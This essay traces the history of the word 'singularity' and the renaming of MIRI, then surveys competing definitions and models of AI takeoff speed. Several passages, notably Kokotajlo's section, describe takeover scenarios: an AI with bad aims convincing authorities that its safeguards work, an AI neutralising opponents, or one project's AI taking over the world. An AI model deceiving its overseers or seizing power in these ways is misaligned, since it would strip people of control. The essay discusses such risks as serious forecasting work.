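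Kurzweil defended the curves by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. He thought the overall trend in technology was predictable in the same way, even though the success of any one project was not. The comparison works only if the failures of different projects are mostly unrelated and so cancel out. A physical limit on chips, or a war that closed the main factories, would affect nearly all projects at once.

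Newspapers took up Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. In April 2006 the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* introduced "singularity" as his discovery. A reader who learned the word there would associate it with Kurzweil's date of 2045 and upgraded human bodies before hearing of Good or Vinge.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky responded to this confusion by setting out three schools. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

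| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after such minds is "absolutely unpredictable" | Vinge |
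| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims are compatible. If technology speeds up its own progress, tools that improve intelligence should arrive sooner than most people expect. Those tools would help build better ones, and the results would probably make the world very strange. A person can believe all of this without being able to give a date for any of it.

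The strong claims contradict each other. A forecast for 2099 drawn from today's computing curve is incompatible with both the event-horizon thesis and the strong intelligence explosion, in which minds running at the speed of transistors, rather than human brains, would drive progress.

Yudkowsky did not explain how the strong event horizon conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion. The claim that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about the period after superhuman minds appear, and the strong event-horizon thesis rules out such predictions. This conflict is milder than the others, though, because someone could expect machines to become vastly more intelligent and still have no idea what they would do.

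The strong event horizon is also the easiest of the three to attack. A weak chess player can't say where Deep Blue will move, but can predict with some confidence that it will win. Hal Finney had made a similar point on the Extropian list in 1998. He wrote that a butterfly understands nothing of human society but is right to avoid large animals, including people. Humans might likewise make a few simple, useful predictions about minds far above their own.

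Yudkowsky was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called "apocalyptism". He had in mind someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article and concludes that crazy nerds expect some huge, unspecified event, and that this is "geek religion". Such a reader has never come across the three theses, so he has not rejected any of them.

Yudkowsky also dismissed a definition from an old Extropian FAQ, in which the Singularity was the moment when technological progress was fastest, just before it began to slow. He objected that nothing followed from this, and that a school of thought needed premises and conclusions, not just a definition.

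In 2007 Yudkowsky wanted people to make these distinctions, but he did not ask them to stop using the word. His essay's own vocabulary has changed since then. According to the copy on his website, it first appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the institute did not adopt that name until 2013.

### Philosophers who kept the word

The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with the same ambiguity by using "singularity" only for Good's intelligence explosion, which he thought was perhaps the word's core sense. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) also describes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

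To explain the strict sense, Chalmers quoted an argument that Yudkowsky had published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by designers who are themselves machines. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed would become infinite by then if nothing stopped it. This version best fits the mathematical term. As Chalmers noted, physical laws rule out infinite speed, though speed might still rise far above the human level. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 based on hardware trends, but he later marked the article obsolete.

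Chalmers separated this "speed explosion" from Good's argument, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. He then set out Good's argument in three premises, using "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse:

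1. There will be AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI++ will follow soon after that.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers meant anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. "Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades. He thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Someone could therefore accept his argument for a singularity and reject all of Kurzweil's dates.

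Chalmers also asked why academics had mostly ignored a subject that Good, an eminent academic, had raised in 1965. He tentatively blamed its "highly speculative flavor". That describes the idea, and he did not suggest that another name would have helped. Academics did discuss his own article, which used the old name. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode* (2012) called it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal, and Chalmers's 2012 reply to 26 commentaries still treated "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as the same thing. This is imperfect evidence that the word was harmless, because Chalmers was already well known and a small institute could not count on the same reception.

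Researchers at the institute were meanwhile moving towards Good's term. In January 2011, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom, who was at Oxford, proposed an essay on the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, the evidence for them and the reasons it mattered. Their abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom 2011), credited the phrase to Good and described a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-comparable AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity. They were already writing about the subject without relying on the word "Singularity" a year and a half before anyone publicly asked for a new name.

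Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, wrote the finished essay with Salamon in 2012. They listed several things they were not assuming, including that Moore's law would continue or that technology would keep following exponential curves. They also declined to say confidently whether AI was near or far. These disclaimers make sense if they expected readers to take them for followers of Kurzweil.

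### The search for a new name

On 19 June 2012 Muehlhauser asked Less Wrong readers to suggest a new name for the institute. He explained that a potential supporter had once sent the institute's short summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. A friend in Britain had told Muehlhauser that he never used the word "Singularity" when discussing AI risks, because the people he knew thought the accelerating-change version was "a bit mental".

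Muehlhauser believed that "singularity" used to mean the intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence or the event horizon, and that Kurzweil's success in 2005 had changed this for most people. The timing fits the newspaper coverage, but the word's earlier meaning was less settled than he suggested. Bostrom and Hanson had complained in 1998 that nobody agreed on it. Kurzweil's book seems to have added a popular new meaning to a word that was already ambiguous.

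The two anecdotes support different explanations, ambiguity and respectability. The AI researcher misunderstood what the institute did, which a clearer word might have prevented. The British friend worried about how he would look to people he knew. But both problems came from Kurzweil's version of the idea, so the two explanations are hard to separate here. If his curves had been a respected theory, being mistaken for a supporter of them would have harmed the institute much less.

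Muehlhauser's own suggestions included the Center for AI Safety, A.I. Impacts Research and the I. J. Good Institute. Readers liked the first best, and several objected that hardly anyone had heard of Good. One reported that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another warned that explaining the different kinds of singularity sounded like "internal doctrinal squabbling" to outsiders. A sceptic asked whether any rigorous evidence supported such an expensive change, and he had a point, because two anecdotes don't show how often the word put people off. Some readers thought the existing name was useful because it attracted people already at ease with strange ideas.

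Ten months before this appeal, the institute had shown little concern about the word. Its August 2011 plan gave priority to research on "creating a positive singularity" and said that publishing more of it would improve the institute's credibility, which would help it raise money and work with talented researchers. The plan is good evidence that the institute wanted to be respectable, but it also shows that the staff did not see the word as an obstacle at the time.

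Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within the next year, but wanted to start collecting and testing ideas. It changed its name just over seven months later.

### The sale of the Summit

The change came early because of a deal with Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008 and which taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and would acquire the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name.

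In the announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that the Singularity Institute would change its name so that nobody would confuse it with Singularity University. The similar names were a separate problem from the word's ambiguity, because people would still have confused two organisations with those names in the same part of California even if everyone had agreed on what "singularity" meant.

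The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave only the second reason, "to reduce brand confusion", and described the new name as part of the agreement. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team to work on Friendly AI. After twelve years of mainly building a movement, the institute planned to spend much more of its income on research. Selling a general technology conference suited that plan, regardless of what the staff thought of the word "Singularity".

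On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It repeated that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. To explain the choice of new name, the staff cited market research in which researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that its work might change over time. The announcement compared the new name with names such as "Santa Fe Institute" and "Institute for Advanced Study", which give little idea of what the members do.

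This is the best evidence in the documents for respectability as the motive, because the institute was choosing a name that researchers would be comfortable with. The evidence is limited, though, because the staff did not say how many researchers they had asked. The advice was also against any narrow name, so it would have ruled out "Center for AI Safety" as well as "Singularity Institute". *The Singularity Wars* recalls that "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in the software industry since the disappointments of the early 1990s, so with "machine intelligence" the institute "managed to ditch two taboo words at once". MIRI did not give this as a reason.

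The same author was pleased that the two organisations had settled the matter with money instead of a quarrel. By his account, they shared almost nothing except the word, and Singularity University had little to do with even Kurzweil's sense of it, because it mostly taught people about the next generation of technology. Its graduates said "I was at Singularity last week", the way others might say they had been at Harvard. He concluded, "Time to stop using the word". One reader replied that the university did help people contribute to accelerating change, which Kurzweil expected to bring about the Singularity.

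### Ambiguity, respectability or a brand agreement?

The agreement with Singularity University best explains when the name changed. In June 2012 Muehlhauser expected the old name to last at least another year, but in December the institute promised to replace it, and it adopted a new one within eight weeks. The agreement doesn't explain why he was already asking for new names in June. Talks about the sale might have begun by then, but he mentioned none, and the problems he described didn't involve a buyer.

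The agreement also doesn't explain other changes of wording. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time at the Singularity Institute, lists his book *Facing the Singularity*. He later renamed it *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, although nothing in the announcements of the sale required him to. A comment of his on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* still uses the old title.

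In 2013 Yudkowsky warned readers that the intelligence explosion was a different thesis from a general economic or technological speedup, "now often termed a 'Singularity'". In 2007 he had listed his own view as one of the word's three meanings, but by 2013 he was leaving the word to people who meant something else. He illustrated the difference with Hanson's model of an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains. Hanson calculated that such an economy would double in size within months. That would be a huge speedup, but the model includes no mind smarter than the smartest human, so it doesn't describe Good's intelligence explosion.

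Bostrom is the clearest case of someone dropping the word without any brand agreement. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had no such name to sell. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that people had used "singularity" "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word "in favor of more precise terminology". He kept "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

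Bostrom gave clarity as his reason, which is believable because he had already complained in 1998 that the word covered several different claims. His remark about its aura suggests that he also disliked its associations. He didn't say that the word would lose him readers or funding, so the passage is stronger evidence that he dropped it because it was ambiguous than that he dropped it to seem respectable.

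Bostrom also separated his argument from growth curves. Hanson had estimated that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 140 with industry. Another change of similar size would bring it down to about two weeks. Bostrom found the pattern suggestive but put little weight on it, and said there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. Readers who rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations would therefore still have to address the book's other arguments.

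The evidence best supports ambiguity as the reason these writers wanted another word, and the brand agreement explains why the institute changed its name when it did. The writers certainly wanted respectability too, but the evidence that the word stood in the way is mostly anecdotal. Other authors were gaining acceptance for the subject under its old name at the same time. In March 2013, less than two months after MIRI took its new name, Marcus Hutter wrote in an endorsement of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, that the Singularity had "finally" become a scientifically acceptable topic. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, but this one would make little sense if the word had still been unusable.

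A new word also could not satisfy critics who objected to the idea itself. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who still writes about the "singularity hypothesis", recalls that the hypothesis drew the "ire" of an expert panel. As he describes it, the hypothesis includes the intelligence explosion, which Bostrom had kept at the centre of his book.

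## What does "takeoff speed" measure?

Writers on AI takeoff have not agreed on what "takeoff speed" measures or on when the measurement should start and end. Some measure how fast a machine's intelligence grows, while others look at the world economy, the share of human work that AI could do, or the pace of AI research. The same events can therefore count as a fast takeoff under one definition and a slow one under another.

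The oldest labels, "hard" and "soft" takeoff, have no numbers attached. *MIRI Conversations*, a commentary on a debate held in 2021, describes a soft takeoff as one in which investment and ability ramp up continuously, so that the world already looks "pretty crazy" when AGI arrives. In a hard takeoff, the development of AGI is a "phase change". These descriptions are mainly about how smooth the change is, and a smooth change can still be fast.

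### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, they disagree at least as much about where an intelligence explosion would happen as about how fast it would be.

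Yudkowsky expected takeoff to happen inside one project. Hanson, summarising that view, described a single computer that goes "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world. Hanson himself expected growth to spread across an economy of many firms. They argued over a figure based on his study of past speedups, in which the economy doubles about once a month and so becomes some 4,000 times larger in a year. Both scenarios are extremely fast, but they differ in whether one project ends up with power over everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested calling that question "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

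Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another, and to keep them to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AIs.

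Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. He distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not make it work better, and only a few inventions, such as sex, changed how it operated. Scientists have likewise added to knowledge without being able to rewire their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would end this separation.

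He illustrated the effect with a bond. If its owner spends the $10 of interest each year, the total return grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth is proportional to what has accumulated, so dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why past trends might stop holding once the output of a process feeds back into it. He did not think equations like these could describe a self-improving AI.

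Yudkowsky thought a real feedback loop would either stall or grow explosively. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can run on its own code, but this speeds it up only once, by perhaps 50 per cent. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. For growth to continue at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

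Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and evolution did not take ten times longer over each step towards it than over the one before. Natural selection therefore met no sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. This is good evidence about intelligence up to the human level, but not much evidence about anything beyond it. Yudkowsky admitted, as a small loophole, that intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where evolution had not.

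Drawing on economic history, Hanson replied that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by a roughly similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the first change was by far the largest. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his account, and that it had not even occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a change in the improving process to cause a future speedup if such changes had not caused the past ones.

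Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on what would let one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson listed about fifteen factors. He thought the gap between competitors would widen if a design depended on a few crucial choices, and narrow if information leaked, standards were shared or firms needed one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of the factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea.

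### Bostrom's bands and his equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures takeoff speed by the calendar time between a machine of roughly human-level intelligence and one that is radically superintelligent. AI Impacts lists his three categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, so the categories are rough and a poor basis for a bet.

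Bostrom also proposed a relation that would determine the speed. The rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. With I for intelligence, O for optimisation power and R for recalcitrance, the relation is:

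dI/dt = O/R

Suppose recalcitrance stays constant and the machine does the design work itself, so effort is proportional to its intelligence, O = cI. Then dI/dt = kI, where k = c/R, and intelligence grows exponentially as I = I₀eᵏᵗ, where I₀ is the starting level. If k is 1 per year, intelligence doubles about every eight months. It is 2.7 times its starting level after one year and 7.4 times after two, and it eventually becomes enormous but is still finite at any given time.

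Now suppose that recalcitrance also falls in proportion as intelligence rises, so R = r/I. The equation becomes dI/dt = aI², where a = c/r. Dividing by I² and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = at, and so:

I = I₀ / (1 − aI₀t)

Intelligence becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/(aI₀). With I₀ set to 1 and a to 1 per year, intelligence reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence becomes infinite at the end of the year. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it follows the same pattern as the argument about ever faster computers that Chalmers quoted.

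A fixed amount of work always adds the same number of units of intelligence when recalcitrance is constant, and the same percentage when it falls as in the second case. Early measurements would barely distinguish the two. In these examples, intelligence after one month is 1.087 with constant recalcitrance and 1.091 with falling recalcitrance. Which case applies also depends on the scale used for intelligence, and there is no agreed unit. Bostrom's equation therefore shows what people need to estimate, but it doesn't give a speed by itself.

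Forecasters have also fitted economic history with curves that reach infinity. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) cites a model by David Roodman whose median projection has world output becoming infinite in 2047. An infinite economy is impossible, so the formula must stop working by then, but the model doesn't show what would happen instead.

### Christiano's two doublings

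Christiano later took the side Hanson had argued in 2008, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first AIs to be scanned human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defended gradual change without assuming that scanned brains would come first.

Christiano defined takeoff speed by growth in world output instead of calendar time. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling (about 19 per cent growth a year) before the first one-year doubling (100 per cent) begins. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling (9 per cent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 per cent a year). If growth jumps straight from 3 per cent to 100 per cent,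 the takeoff is fast.

This "slow" has little to do with Bostrom's. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again by 2035, and machines went from human level to superintelligence in the same five years, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. If governments instead kept human-level AI out of most industries for thirty years while it gradually improved, and then let it in all at once, the takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

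Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The weaker AI will already transform the world. If a company could raise money for a world-changing system, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier for a weaker one, because the weaker one would earn huge profits in the meantime.

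A slow takeoff therefore means larger effects sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives ten years from now in two worlds. In the fast-takeoff world, output grows by 3 per cent a year until then and ends up 34 per cent larger. In the slow-takeoff world, it grows by 3 per cent a year for six years and by 19 per cent a year for the last four, and ends up about 140 per cent larger. People in the slow-takeoff world live through far more upheaval before superintelligence arrives.

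AI Impacts checked whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented, and found two apparent precedents in estimates of past world output. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff by this test. The record since 3000 BC supports Christiano, but the estimates for prehistory are sparse, and the earlier of the two exceptions includes the beginning of agriculture, a change as large as the one he was trying to forecast.

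### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section and then discussed it with him. Their first disagreement in the transcript is about the word "sooner" (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky objected that using it means holding the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, when the two sides also disagree about that date. In his picture, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, but it reaches the top later. Measured from 2021, the large effects of a slow takeoff might therefore come later than those of a fast one. The two-worlds example above depends on the assumption he rejected, that superintelligence arrives in the same year in both.

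Christiano had described his opponents as expecting growth to jump from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent. Yudkowsky said this was not his view either. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until "everybody falls over dead", with no year of 3,000 per cent growth. He was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system, over a few days, as the first one-year doubling, which would make his forecast a fast takeoff. If that does not count, Christiano's test gives no result for his forecast, because nobody would be alive to record a doubling. Astral Codex Ten likewise remarked that the test would probably work if somebody could put a dollar value on what the machines built for themselves.

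Yudkowsky mainly objected to the inference that a slightly worse machine would have a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but they cannot get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no digital currency that came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano argued in his essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the chimpanzee example still shows that a small change to a brain can produce abilities across a huge range of new tasks.

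He also doubted that weaker AI could get past the law and bureaucracy in time to double the economy. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay came from approval, so designing one in an hour would change little. Governments could raise output a great deal by opening borders and permitting more housing, but they choose not to. This argument makes a four-year doubling less likely, but it is about politics and doesn't show how smoothly AI's abilities will grow.

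Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 gives very different results from one of 1.001. The comparison is better evidence for a threshold than for speed. At 1.001, the reaction needs about 700 rounds to double. If each round of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take nearly sixty years. A threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, which requires a factor well above 1 or very short rounds.

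### Smooth progress and sudden growth

Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as fast when AI improves without any jump. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* pointed out that AI might grow steadily while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and show up in the growth figures only when it was about to overtake everything else.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows. The table holds human output at 1.

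| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Total output then | Total output four years earlier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | Slow |
| 3 times | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | On the border |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Fast |

If AI output triples each year, the economy almost doubles in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, and ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling. If AI output quadruples each year, the economy grows by only half in those four years, even though growth is smooth in both cases.

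Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold when he wrote this reply. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but nearly all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the border. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance to the kind of abrupt leap that Yudkowsky's side expected. He also thought the model exaggerated the speed, because people and machines working together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. One participant in the discussion thought this effect was too small to matter.

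Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow could also depend on accounting methods. Christiano expected that it would count as fast under some ways of valuing AI research and slow under others, so the distinction is a weak guide to whether people will have time to react.

### Why Kokotajlo rejected GDP

Kokotajlo, who was also the contact author for the AI Impacts study of precedents, argued in December 2020 that economic growth was the wrong thing to measure. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would lead to both that point and faster economic growth, each after its own delay. Nobody had shown that the same abilities would cause both, or that the delays would match.

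He described many ways control could be lost first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be affordable as the power behind a political faction. Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. Persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. An AI with bad aims might only need to convince the authorities that its safeguards worked, which plenty of respected people would probably already be saying.

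Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already fairly clear whose culture would shape the world. Yet world output was still following its long-standing trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against leaning heavily on the analogy, which includes nothing like an AI with the wrong goals, but it does show that power can change hands on a vast scale without much effect on growth figures. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, added that new technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can even slow growth at first, while firms pay for the changeover.

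Kokotajlo proposed to call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller failures give warning before any catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many more people worry about the risk.
- Many projects share the progress, and no few of them dominate it.
- The world has already become strange, with important things happening fast.

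He then described cases where this definition and Christiano's disagree. In one, weaker AI earns huge profits and alarms everybody, but companies need years to deploy it. People lose control of AI after many warnings, and economic growth later jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff slow, but it is fast by Christiano's test. In the other case, a government seizes the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, which goes through a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff fast, but it is slow by Christiano's test.

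The five conditions are closer than GDP to what worries people about AI, but they don't combine into a single measure of speed. Warnings might be plentiful while one company holds all the power, and Kokotajlo gave no rule for weighing one condition against another. He accepted this, and thought it mattered more to define the right thing than to be precise. Christiano remained unconvinced after they discussed it, partly because he expected companies to bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions.

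### "Slow" that may be faster

Ordinary readers take "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts longer. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says its author made this mistake for a long time. The author also thought that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, bring powerful AI earlier. The post says the word "slow" has caused much wasted argument, and warns that policy makers will confuse smoothness with the time left to prepare. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard".

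The complaint is fair, but the proposed words solve only part of the problem. "Smooth" describes the shape of a curve, and people still need a word for how long the climb takes and a date for when it begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compared gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are close in height but the slope is still dangerously steep.

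### From a fifth of the work to all of it

That post was about a model by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do 100 per cent. Astral Codex Ten simplifies this to 20 per cent of jobs, but an AI might do a fifth of the tasks in every office without being able to take over a single job.

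Davidson estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to get from one point to the other. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles it. Growing investment, better chips and AI that helps with the research all raise effective compute. His central estimate was that getting from the first point to the second would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

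Davidson's measure tracks what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The red tape Yudkowsky describes would therefore delay takeoff by Christiano's definition but not by Davidson's. How long takeoff lasts is also separate from when it starts. According to a later account by other forecasters, the model put AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and newer data moved that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone could accept that takeoff may start sooner and still expect it to take three years.

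### Returns to research

By 2025 the modelling had moved closer to Good's mechanism. Forethought, the research group Davidson had joined, treats the software intelligence explosion as the classic case, in which AI improves its own algorithms and data without additional chips.

Whether this happens depends on the returns to research. Better software increases the amount of research that AI can do. If the extra research improves the software by a larger proportion than the original improvement did, progress accelerates. If it improves the software by a smaller proportion, progress slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out these two outcomes, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra named "foom" and "fizzle" respectively.

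Modellers often write this condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does research at a rate proportional to its software's quality. If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes the same time, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and quality in the model reaches infinity in finite time unless a physical limit stops it. If r is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

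In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two obstacles that the condition on r leaves out. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They thought researchers might find ways around both.

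Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measured the size of such an explosion by how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into a single year. Forethought's summary of the paper puts the chance of more than three years' progress at about 60 per cent and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. The paper illustrates the result with AI researchers that think 120 times faster than people and whose lead over the best human expert is about three times that expert's lead over a typical one. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact figures.

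*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the estimates of r come from weak data and badly specified models. It finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but very uncertain, and calls for experiments designed to settle the question. The uncertainty matters because an error that moves r from 1.2 to 0.8, across the threshold of 1, changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

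### Coding, taste and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, measures takeoff by milestones in AI ability rather than GDP. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an "Automated Coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second ends when AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The third ends with superintelligence, a system whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the typical professional.

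The group measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December 2025 model gave a 26 per cent chance that this would take less than a year and a 43 per cent chance that it would take less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

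The fastest runs of the model usually involve what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. This use of "singularity" keeps the word's older mathematical sense. In the group's earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took three months, an infinite series of doublings would take ten months in total. In the median case of the newer model, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last when only taste is improving, so the tenth alone would take more than fifteen months. Doublings still got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. AI can also reach superintelligence without this kind of singularity, through growth in computing power.

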